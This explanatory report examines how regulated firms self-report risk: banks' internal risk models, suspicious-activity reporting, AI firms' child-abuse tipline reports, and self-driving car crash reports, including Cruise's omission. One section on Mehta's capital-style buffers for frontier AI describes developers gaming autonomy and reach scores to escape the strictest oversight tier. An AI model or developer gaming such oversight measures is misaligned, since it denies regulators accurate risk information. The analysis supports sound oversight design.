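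Banks averaged 0.54 breaches a quarter over the whole period, close to the 0.63 expected in 63 trading days, so the models look accurate overall. But the average was only 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, which suggests that banks were overstating their risk. It rose to 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, during the financial crisis, and fell back to 0.15 afterwards.

A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, but it should still breach that VaR on one day in a hundred. Begley and his colleagues could therefore relate the number of breaches to capital without working out how much risk each bank was taking. They compared each bank with itself over time and removed the effect of events that hit all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's ratio of equity to assets was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more breaches during that quarter.

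They estimate that this corresponds to understating VaR by about 20%. The table above supports a similar figure, since 1.17 breaches on top of the expected 0.63 would mean the model covered about 97% of days. A bank that understated VaR by this much all year would probably be in the yellow or red zone. If it did so for only one quarter and was accurate for the other three, it would expect 3.75 breaches and would stay in the green zone about two-thirds of the time.

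A temporary understatement can therefore be worth the risk for a bank short of capital. Begley and colleagues point out that such a bank needs relief now and may find it easier to raise money by the time a penalty arrives. Kaplow and Shavell's model of self-reporting leaves this out, because in it a dollar is worth the same to the company today as next year. The effect was also much larger just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, when regulators most needed reliable estimates. In the last quarter of 2008, equity one standard deviation lower was associated with 4.35 more breaches.

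### Two estimates of the same borrower

Banks' estimates of loan risk are harder to check, because most borrowers never default and a bad year for the economy can make an honest estimate look wrong. Researchers have instead compared several banks' estimates of the probability that the same borrower will default within a year. Loan contracts commonly treat a default on one loan as a default on all of them, so every lender to a company is estimating the same probability.

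Germany's introduction of Basel II created such a comparison. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the study by Behn and colleagues chose to use their own models, but they made about half of the loans. These banks had to move their loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. During the transition they reported default estimates for all their loans, but a low estimate reduced the capital a bank had to hold only if the loan was in an approved portfolio. The same company could therefore have loans from two banks, only one of which needed less capital if it gave the company a low estimate.

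The study used the German central bank's register of large loans to compare banks' estimates of default risk for the same company in the same year. Estimates used to set capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than those that were not, which reduced the requirement for a typical borrower by 12.5% to 17.5%. They were also lower than actual default rates. If banks had used the actual rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

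This is more striking because banks had to start with the portfolios whose models performed well and had plenty of data, so the approved portfolios should have had the more accurate estimates.

*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, a working paper (Plosser and Santos, 2014), made a similar comparison in the United States. Several banks often share one large loan, and US regulators collect each bank's estimate of the borrower's default probability. The data cover 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. The paper measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median for the same loan in the same quarter. On average, one bank's estimates were 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it.

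Banks with less capital gave lower default estimates. A bank's Tier 1 ratio is its core capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, which count each asset in proportion to its estimated risk. When the ratio was one percentage point lower, default estimates were 0.07 percentage points lower on average, compared with a typical estimate of 0.7%. Across whole portfolios, the difference between banks with weak and strong capital could reach one percentage point. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), also found that banks with less capital reported lower risk.

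The median is a weaker benchmark than actual defaults. If all the banks sharing a loan understate its risk, the median falls too, and comparing each bank with it won't reveal the problem. The German study, which has default rates, suggests that this is a real possibility.

### Deliberate understatement or honest error

An honest modeller makes mistakes in both directions, and those mistakes should not depend on how badly the bank needs capital. In all three studies, the mistakes did depend on that need, so simple incompetence cannot explain the pattern. However, a bank's capital may be correlated with other factors that affect its estimates.

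A bank that is relaxed about risk, for example, might hold little capital and sincerely believe that its borrowers are safe. Plosser and Santos tested this by following each bank over time and found that its risk estimates still fell when its capital ratio did. The link was stronger for borrowers without publicly traded shares, because less public information about them leaves a bank more room for judgement.

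The crisis could also innocently explain the trading results, since a bank that failed to see it coming might both lose capital and have an outdated model. Begley and colleagues used the boundary of the yellow zone to test this explanation. A bank that is already likely to land in the zone has less to lose from another breach, but its model should be about as good as that of a bank just below the boundary. Banks with four to eight breaches in the past three quarters averaged 2.38 breaches in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. When the comparison covered only banks with two to seven past breaches, the averages were 2.48 and 0.50.

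This evidence is useful but weaker than the size of the difference suggests. Only 24 observations were above the boundary, and breaches tend to cluster in turbulent markets, when any model that relies on past prices lags behind. The link between low capital and later breaches was also stronger above the boundary, though this result narrowly missed conventional statistical significance.

Interest rates give the best indication of what banks believed. In Germany, banks charged higher interest on loans in the approved portfolios than on their other loans, despite reporting lower default probabilities for the former. The US study found that low-capital banks' reported estimates explained less of the interest rates they charged. If a bank had honestly misjudged its borrowers, its interest rates should reflect the same misjudgement.

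The loan studies' findings on which borrowers' default risk banks understate most are weak evidence of strategy, because the incentive to save capital can explain opposite patterns. The formula that turns default estimates into capital is steepest for the safest borrowers, so a small cut in their estimates saves the most. The German study found the most understatement among these borrowers and took this as a sign of strategy. The US study found more among risky borrowers and also took it as a sign of strategy, on the grounds that a bank must cut a risky borrower's estimate further to save the same capital. Part of the disagreement may come from measuring the US gaps in percentage points, which are naturally larger for borrowers with high default rates.

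All of this can happen without anyone falsifying a number. In Germany, estimates did not drop when an existing loan relationship moved to the new rules. The worst understatement was in loans that banks made after the reform. In 2010, the estimates for these loans fell short of actual default rates by about one percentage point more than the estimates for loans made just before the reform. Behn and colleagues say their findings are not about outright fraud, and compare them to Goodhart's law. A bank can choose the most favourable of several defensible models, or lend more to companies whose risk its model understates, and an inspector who checks the calculations would still find them correct.

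### Floors, approvals and test portfolios

Regulators have responded partly by limiting how much a model can save. Under the latest Basel standards, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard formulas would give:

risk-weighted assets used = the larger of (the model's figure) and (0.725 × the standard figure)

Suppose a bank's standard figure is €100 billion. If its own model produces €60 billion, it must use the floor of €72.5 billion instead. The floor limits the damage from a bad model whether or not the error was deliberate, so the regulator does not have to prove intent. But a bank with an honest figure of €85 billion can still report €75 billion and stay above the floor. The floor also partly restores the problem that models were supposed to solve, because a bank whose assets really do merit €60 billion can replace safe loans with riskier ones that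 pay better, and its requirement will not rise until its model's figure passes €72.5 billion.

Stricter approval is another response, but the German evidence suggests that it is not enough alone. German supervisors examined each model before it could affect a bank's capital requirement, and banks had to show that they had used the model internally for at least three years. The approved models still understated risk. Many banks ran more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and supervisors had too few staff to examine them all promptly. The cost of compliance also kept smaller banks from using their own models. The large banks that used models increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others.

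Regulators can also give every bank the same test portfolio to value, so that any difference in the answers comes from the models. Plosser and Santos cite a 2012 exercise by Britain's Financial Services Authority, which found differences between banks' estimates for a hypothetical set of loans. The EU's 2013 capital directive required banks that use internal models to take part in such exercises every year.

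Regulators can use a test portfolio to identify an outlier, but not to determine which bank is right. Banks also know they are being tested, unlike in the comparison of shared loans, which uses estimates for loans they actually hold. Plosser and Santos warn that if regulators compare banks formally, each bank may report what it expects the others to report, so the estimates would agree more closely but contain less information.

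The EU and the UK are letting banks keep using their own models for many loans and adding the floor. Under EU legislation adopted in 2024, the floor is 55% in 2026 and rises in steps to 72.5% in 2030. In 2025 the European Commission postponed the new trading-book rules for a second time, to January 2027. The UK scheduled its floor to begin at 60% in January 2027, along with the new standard formulas for trading risk. It gave banks another year to move to the new rules for trading models.

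The US Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), proposed jointly with two other agencies, would go further by removing internal models for loans and for operational risks such as fraud. A standard formula would become the default for trading risk. Banks could use a model only with approval, which would depend on how well the model performed at each trading desk, according to *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a summary by the law firm Simpson Thacher.

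The proposal also replaces VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules* (2026). Unlike VaR, this measure rises if the worst losses grow. On 1 December 2026 the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise its rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). They would take effect two quarters after adoption.

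Relying less on banks' models can make capital measures harder to manipulate, but it does not necessarily raise capital requirements, and regulators can still set them too low. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* estimates that recent US rules and proposals would together cut required Tier 1 capital by 5.6% to 7.9%.

### Capital-style buffers for frontier AI

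Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes to adapt the Basel approach to the AI systems that developers use inside their own companies. Riskier systems would need larger safety buffers, in the form of more testing, independent audits and tighter limits on what the system can do. The main measure of risk is

effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train the system. Autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1 for how independently the system can act and how many other systems and users it could affect. Two other measures cover how thoroughly experts have tried to make the system misbehave and how consistently it behaves safely under pressure.

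In Mehta's worked example, a developer trains a system with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and uses it as a research agent. The best estimates are 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, which give a score of 3.15 × 10²⁵. Because the developer has disclosed only part of what the system can do, the regulator uses the top of the plausible ranges, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the score to 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the illustrative threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest tier.

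The testing measure discounts hours by testers who lack independence or full access, so 1,680 hours count as only 588, short of the required 1,000. The system also falls below the standard for consistent behaviour. Until an independent audit is complete, the developer must therefore stop the system from writing to software that other systems rely on.

Using the top of the range penalizes secrecy, but it also gives the developer a reason to argue for narrow ranges. If the developer persuaded the regulator that autonomy was at most 0.70 and reach at most 0.20, the score would be 4.2 × 10²⁵ and the system would leave the strictest tier without having changed.

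Mehta calls gaming the most structurally important way the scheme could fail, and compares it directly to banks choosing favourable assumptions. The proposed remedies also come from banking. Standard tables would specify how to score autonomy and reach, developers would publish their own score beside the standard one, and outside auditors could check both.

These remedies could make scores more consistent, but banking regulators can also compare a bank's estimates with outcomes, and the AI scheme has no such check. A bank's VaR is tested against 250 daily trading results a year, though a moderate understatement often passes even then. Loan estimates can eventually be compared with actual defaults. No daily result shows that a reach score of 0.15 should have been 0.25. Mehta acknowledges that AI has no balance sheet to audit and that the ratios could give false assurance, and proposes testing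 the measures in pilot exercises that simulate attacks and security failures.

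## Suspicious-transaction reports: when silence is punished

Banks have reason to understate their own risks, because a high estimate means they must hold more capital. When they report on their customers, they have more reason to report too much than too little. US banks must tell the government about transactions that might involve terrorist financing or money laundering, which means moving money to hide where it came from. A bank that fails to report one may face a large fine, while a bank that reports an innocent customer usually loses only the time it took to fill in the form.

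### The duty to report

Banks file two main kinds of report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury that passes them on to investigators. They must file a currency transaction report whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Launderers avoid this by splitting large deposits into smaller ones. Since 1996 banks have therefore also had to file a suspicious activity report on any transaction they find suspicious, generally of $5,000 or more, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

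The rules leave "suspicious" vague on purpose, so that launderers cannot plan around a definition. As a result, a bank can never be sure that a transaction was safe to leave out. AmSouth Bank paid $50 million for failing to file reports. FinCEN imposed penalties of more than $1.3 billion on three companies in the 2025 fiscal year, and in August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, the law that requires both kinds of report. Banks are not fined for reporting lawful transactions, and FinCEN has estimated that a suspicious activity report takes a compliance officer between half an hour and three hours.

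### Takáts's model of crying wolf

Előd Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006) models how this imbalance affects the information in the reports. In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the customer is laundering money. It then files a report or stays silent, but it cannot convey how suspicious it is. The government decides how hard to investigate reported and unreported transactions, and it fines the bank if it prosecutes laundering that the bank did not report.

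The bank will report even a transaction that looks innocent if

*c* < *β* × *I* × *F*

where *c* is the cost of filing, *β* is the chance that an innocent-looking transaction is laundering after all, *I* is the chance that the government uncovers the truth about an unreported transaction, and *F* is the fine.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 transactions are laundering and that the bank's signal is right 80% of the time. Then 260 transactions look suspicious, of which 80 are laundering, and 740 look innocent, of which 20 are laundering. The bank pays $100 to monitor each transaction and $100 to file each report. The government can determine whether 260 of the transactions are laundering, and it concentrates on the most likely ones.

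| Fine per missed case | What the bank does | Reports | Laundering cases reported | Cases prosecuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | Does not monitor | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| $30,000 | Reports what looks suspicious | 260 | 80 | 65 |
| $60,000 | Reports everything | 1,000 | 100 | 26 |

With a $5,000 fine, the bank would rather risk the penalty than pay for monitoring, so the government has no reports to help it choose which transactions to investigate. A $30,000 fine makes monitoring worthwhile, but the bank still doesn't report transactions that look innocent, because each has only a 2.7% chance of being laundering and the government would uncover only about 7% of those cases. The expected fine is $57, less than the $100 cost of a report. At $60,000 the expected fine rises to $114, and the bank reports these transactions too. The government then has a report on every transaction, so it knows no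 more about which ones to investigate than it did with no reports. Takáts calls this rise and fall in useful information an "Information Laffer curve", after the idea that tax revenue first rises and then falls as the tax rate goes up.

A fee of $20 per report would solve the problem in this example. Filing would cost $120, more than the $114 expected fine, so the bank would stop reporting transactions that look innocent. It would still report the suspicious ones, because failing to report one would cost it about $1,300 on average. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole without weakening the incentive.

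Cutting the fine to $30,000 would work just as well here, but a lower fine doesn't always work. If software reduced the cost of filing to $30 while monitoring still cost $100, any fine large enough to make the bank monitor would also make it report everything, so only a fee would work of these two remedies. Takáts also concludes that the best fine falls as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government investigates more, which by itself makes it riskier for banks not to report.

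The argument that excess reports do harm depends heavily on the assumption that a report is a simple yes or no. Real suspicious activity reports run to several pages, and investigators can use the details to decide which ones to read closely. The more a bank can credibly tell investigators about how strongly it suspects a transaction, the less harm excess weak reports will do.

### Evidence that banks over-report

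Takáts found a pattern in US data that fits the model. FinCEN's fines for neglecting suspicious activity reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports banks filed each year grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after 2001. Yet prosecutions with money laundering as the most serious offence peaked in 1999 and then declined. This pattern is suggestive, but it rests on a few annual totals, and prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases. FinCEN provided more direct evidence in 2005, when it warned that institutions were coming to believe they should file more reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

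Evidence from Italy, however, suggests that pressure can improve reporting. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used confidential supervisory data to compare banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with some kind of intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is compatible with Takáts's model, in which pressure improves reporting until the fine passes a certain point. Italian banks may not have reached that point.

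### Alerts and archives

US institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports.

Suppose an agency has enough staff to read 500 reports, which it picks at random. If banks file 1,000 reports, 100 of them useful, the staff will find about 50 useful ones. If banks become more cautious and file 10,000, 110 of them useful, the staff will find five or six.

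But investigators also search the reports for suspects they already know about. They can search 10,000 reports as easily as 1,000, and they are better off with 110 useful reports than with 100. The harm from over-reporting therefore depends on whether investigators use the reports to find new suspects or to learn more about known ones.

Banks' suspicious-transaction reports both start investigations and give investigators an archive to search, but the archive seems to matter more. Of the investigations that the criminal branch of the US tax authority opened in 2025, 11.7% began with a bank's filing, while 88.6% had at least one filing about the main suspect. Government users searched FinCEN's data 63.9 million times that year. The branch's chief, Guy Ficco, called the filings "essential puzzle pieces" for following financial trails, according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings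 in nearly all investigations*.

GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to access only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. The figure does not cover suspicious activity reports. It also cannot show that the other 94.6% are useless, because nobody knows at the time of filing whose name will matter, and a report may sit unread for years before an investigator needs it. This is the authorities' best answer to figures that suggest most reports go to waste.

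The argument that old reports can help later cases would justify almost any number of reports, so it needs evidence of how often they do. A report that names a suspect may have contributed nothing to the case, since institutions file more than 26 million of these reports a year and many people who handle large sums will be named in one. In a FinCEN survey of about 1,400 users, 91% of those who search the data called it valuable, but FinCEN cautions that low response rates may limit the findings.

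Better evidence is scarce because, as GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) explains, law enforcement agencies usually don't track whether the reports were useful. FinCEN therefore cannot tell banks which ones helped. Banks rarely find out that a report was unnecessary, although they do learn from fines when they should have filed one.

### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

US regulators have begun to ease the pressure. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted US companies from reporting who owns them, and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. In September 2025 it issued guidance on sharing information across borders. More importantly for banks, FinCEN (2026) published a proposal in April that would let them concentrate on higher-risk customers and activities. The main banking regulators have proposed matching rules, under which they would act on "significant or systemic" failures rather than isolated or technical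 ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

In Takáts's terms, the proposal would lower the expected fine for a single missed report, which is the remedy he suggests when fines are too high. A bank could then leave out a doubtful case with less fear of a penalty. But the consultancy K2 Integrity points out that the proposal does not change the reporting requirements. It was still a proposal in October 2026, and Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, reported a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or just weaker.

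The Treasury is also considering higher dollar thresholds for currency transaction reports and suspicious activity reports, and may take into account how long a bank has known the customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). The $10,000 cash threshold dates from 1972 and, adjusted for inflation, would have been about $72,880 in 2023. FinCEN calculated that doubling both thresholds would have cut currency transaction reports by 65% in 2018, but suspicious activity reports by only 21%.

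A higher threshold would remove reports of small transactions, however suspicious, and keep reports of large ones that banks file purely out of caution. A fee would do more to discourage defensive reports, but none of these reforms includes one. A joint statement by the regulators in September 2026 may help banks resolve doubts without filing a report. It confirmed that a bank may ask a customer about the purpose of a transaction or the source of the money, as long as it does not reveal that a suspicious activity report exists.

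### AI companies and the child-protection tipline

A similar problem arose in 2025 with reports from AI companies. US law requires online companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material that they become aware of to the CyberTipline, a clearing house run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's count of reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. If the count measured harm, the problem would have grown more than twentyfold in a year.

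NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* shows that more than 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports came from Amazon AI Services. Amazon scanned images and videos from the public web before training its models on them, and reported every possible match with known abuse material. The reports contained no information about offenders or victims that police could act on. Amazon had told NCMEC in 2024 that its reports would lack this information, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

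Amazon later had people review its 1,098,047 matches. It confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 99.6% as false positives. A spokesperson said that Amazon had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" for scanning. The company said it aimed to avoid missing anything and did not mention fear of a fine, so the parallel with banks is imperfect. But Takáts's model would predict such over-reporting when filing costs almost nothing.

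The reporting form made matters worse because it had only one checkbox for "Generative AI", which companies ticked for AI-generated images, for users' attempts to make them, and for real photographs found in training data. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces how this misled the public. NCMEC received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, and the *New York Times* presented them as a flood of AI-generated abuse images. The press release for a Senate bill then cited the article. Amazon had sent 380,000 of those reports and said none of them concerned AI-generated material.

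The misunderstanding lasted about six months, until Bloomberg investigated in January 2026. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false positives only the week before. It also said that a better form would not be enough, because companies decide how much detail to give.

AI-generated abuse material was still a serious problem. Excluding Amazon's reports, NCMEC counted more than 182,000 that involved offenders possessing, making or trying to make such material. Amazon's reports were only about 5% of the 21.3 million that the tipline received, and they came through a separate account, so they probably harmed the statistics more than urgent casework. Other companies also sent thin reports. More than half of those from Character Technologies, X.AI and nine other companies lacked enough information to show where the offence had occurred. NCMEC says that reports from Amazon, X.AI and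 the dating app Grindr improved in early 2026.

### Designing AI incident laws

A law that fines AI developers only for the incidents they fail to report would give them the same incentive to over-report that banks have. Developers could do so with less effort, because software can scan millions of conversations and file a report on each one it flags. The regulator's count of reports would then rise, reflecting the sensitivity of the software as much as the behaviour of the AI systems.

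Takáts's fee is less suitable for AI developers. A bank reports on its customers, but an AI developer reports on its own product and already has reasons to keep quiet, including the fear of stricter rules, so a fee would give it one more. The developer might over-report trivial events, which are safe to disclose, and still hold back a serious one.

The regulator could instead require each report to state what happened, how the company detected it and whether a person had checked it. It could also require companies to keep the underlying evidence so that the regulator could examine a random sample. A random sample of 200 of Amazon's reports would contain fewer than one confirmed case on average, so even a check that small would have exposed the problem. NCMEC could not have done that check from the reports alone, because Amazon had not included the files.

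## Crash reports from self-driving cars

Makers of self-driving cars already have to tell regulators about harm that involves their software. Crashes should be easier to count than most AI incidents, because they leave damaged vehicles, police records and insurance claims. But the two main US data sources depend on what the companies choose to count. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, collects crash reports. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for self-driving cars in the state, has long collected reports of "disengagements", when a human takes over from the software.

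### What the federal order counts

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in June 2021. The order covers automated driving systems, such as Waymo's, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. It also covers Level 2 systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a human driver must stay attentive.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) is the current version of the reporting order. A company must report a crash within five days if its system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and someone was killed or taken to hospital, an air bag went off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist was hit. For automated driving systems, it must also report crashes after which any vehicle was towed, and send monthly reports on most crashes that only damaged property. Because of the 30-second window, a company can't avoid a report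 by pointing out that the software handed control back just before impact.

NHTSA sets these criteria, but the company applies them. Its duty to report a crash begins when it has notice of it from any source, including a news story or a customer's complaint, even if it has not verified the facts. A carmaker whose cars transmit data after a collision will therefore learn of more crashes than one that waits for complaints. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer testing organisation, urged NHTSA to make sure no serious incident goes unreported because of how a manufacturer chooses to access its vehicle data.

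Tesla files about 85% of the industry's crash reports on Level 2 systems, covering nearly 4,000 crashes (Lambert, 2026, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*). Lambert believes that Tesla's customers drive more miles with such systems than any other company's customers. The 85% share is therefore weak evidence of whether Tesla's system is more dangerous than its rivals'.

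### Why disengagements were a poor measure

Since 2014, California has required companies with testing permits to report each year how often safety drivers took control because of a technology failure or another concern, events known as disengagements. Test cars covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV. Journalists commonly divided each company's miles by its disengagements and ranked the companies by the result.

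The company decides which takeovers count, and its definition greatly affects the reported rate. In its report for 2018, Apple said it had at first counted every takeover, which came to about one per mile. From July it counted only "important" disengagements, those that might otherwise have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation. It then reported 28 in about 56,000 miles, or one every 2,000 miles. The narrower definition may well be more sensible, but nobody could compare Apple's later figures with its earlier ones, or with those of a company that used a different definition.

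Companies also choose where to test. Suppose safety drivers have to take over from the same software once every 1,000 miles in a city centre and once every 20,000 miles in quiet suburbs. A company that does 90% of its testing in the city will report about one disengagement per 1,100 miles. If it does 90% in the suburbs, it will report about one per 6,900 miles and look six times better, although its engineers will probably learn less. A company could also improve its figure by telling safety drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which would make the tests more dangerous. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, argued in a 2020 essay, *The Disengagement Myth*, that the figures did not show whether a car was ready for commercial service.

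California changed its reporting rules in 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, companies must now report miles travelled, system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles, and the state has expanded collision reporting. During the consultation, commenters supported reporting system failures instead of disengagements.

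The company must still judge whether a malfunction amounts to a system failure. Hard braking is less open to dispute because a sensor can measure it, but a company might reduce the count by making its cars brake more gently, even when they ought to brake hard. The rules also create a source of data outside the companies. According to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, police officers have been able since July 2026 to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a self-driving car apparently break a traffic law, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours.

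### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) and injuring her severely.

Cruise met officials from several agencies the next day. More than 100 of its employees already knew about the dragging, according to an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired. Its staff meant to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", and they did not mention the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel concluded poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing all of the footage. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Cruise's written report to NHTSA under the Standing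 General Order described the crash but left out the dragging.

The DMV learned from another government agency that the car had moved again. It asked Cruise for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

| Authority | Date | Financial penalty |
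|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 |

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators, but Cruise later admitted, in an agreement with the Justice Department, that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

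The suspension did far more damage than the fines. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide, and in December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost and growing competition. A company that expects to lose its permit if it reports frankly has a strong reason to leave out the worst detail. But Cruise was likely to be caught, since a video existed and rescuers had found the woman under the car, so withholding that detail was unwise even if the company considered only its own interests. California's new rules allow the DMV to limit a fleet's size, area or speed when safety requires it. This gives the regulator a milder option than suspension and may make companies less afraid to report.

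Cruise could omit the most important fact partly because a standard form can easily miss it. Companies reporting to NHTSA state how the vehicle was moving before the crash, but they would normally describe what it did afterwards in the written narrative. A regulator that only counted crashes would have recorded this one correctly without learning about the software's most dangerous mistake.

### Tesla's late reports

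In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into crash reports that Tesla had filed several months or more after the crashes. Most had been due within one or five days after Tesla learned of the crash. Tesla said that a problem with its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the problem (NHTSA, 2025).

If that explanation is correct, Tesla failed to notice crashes promptly but did not conceal them. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) shows how a regulator can test such a claim. NHTSA listed more than 120 reports and asked when Tesla first received notice of each crash and when the first employee learned of it. It also requested a history of system outages and of faults in the cars' communication equipment, which it could compare with the dates of the missing reports. NHTSA had also received allegations that customers had told Tesla about crashes that never entered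 the federal data, so it asked for a list of those too.

Late reports make the most recent months look safer than they were, and they delay investigations. On 28 November 2023 a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's more advanced Level 2 system, was in a fatal crash. Tesla reported it seven months later, on 27 June 2024, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The next day Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects when glare or dust is impairing the cameras. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents NHTSA had identified if it had been installed in those cars. NHTSA's investigation of the problem now covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

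According to the same document, Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all FSD crashes. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during part of the period it examined.

Tesla sent a first response to the late-reporting inquiry in November 2025 and asked NHTSA to keep the marked material confidential "in perpetuity". In January 2026, it asked for more time in another investigation and complained that answering several inquiries at once, including the one on late reports, was "unduly burdensome", according to Electrek (2026). NHTSA does not appear to have announced a finding or a penalty since. The maximum fine for a related series of violations is about $139 million.

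Tesla also keeps most details of its crashes from the public. It redacts the narrative in 99.9% of its reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none, according to Lambert. NHTSA receives the full text, but the redactions make it harder for outsiders to notice an omission like Cruise's. Lambert has had to identify fatal crashes by matching the date, place and vehicle in the redacted reports with local news stories. Under the order, companies can request confidentiality for the narrative but are instructed to keep such requests narrow, and NHTSA can refuse them.

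### How the 2025 amendment changed the count

NHTSA raised the reporting threshold in June 2025. The table shows which crashes left the data.

| Type of crash | Before the amendment | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | Reported | Reported |
| Level 2 car involved, a vehicle towed, none of the above | Reported | Not reported |
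| Self-driving car involved, property damage above $1,000 | Reported | Reported |
| Self-driving car hits a vehicle or object, or is the only vehicle involved, damage of $1,000 or less | Reported | Reported |
| Another vehicle hits a self-driving car, damage of $1,000 or less | Reported | Not reported |

The order no longer requires companies to report self-driving crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage, unless the self-driving car hit something. The Automotive Service Association (2025), a trade group for repair shops, left out this exception when it described the change. Companies also estimate the damage themselves, because the order tells them to report damage that they "reasonably" expect to exceed $1,000.

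This changes the mix of reported crashes as well as their number. Suppose a fleet has 100 minor crashes a year. In 60 of them another vehicle hits the self-driving car, and in half of those the damage is $1,000 or less. If the company stops reporting those 30 crashes, its total falls from 100 to 70, and the share in which its own car hit something rises from 40% to 57%, although the cars drive exactly as before. Someone could wrongly conclude from the lower total that the cars had become safer, or from the higher share that they had become less safe.

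The change was reasonable, since gentle bumps from behind provide little information about the software and take time to report. Researchers can still compare years by using only categories whose definitions stayed the same, such as crashes with an air bag deployment, though this leaves them fewer crashes to study. Consumer Reports objected to the exclusions and said the amendment did not meaningfully address under-reporting.

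### Miles, roads and human drivers

The federal order does not require companies to report how many cars they operate or how far those cars travel. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in about eight months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026), but outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate without the mileage.

Reports without mileage can still show what kinds of crashes occur. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) sorts 1,493 crashes in the federal data by what the vehicles were doing beforehand. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a way to rank companies.

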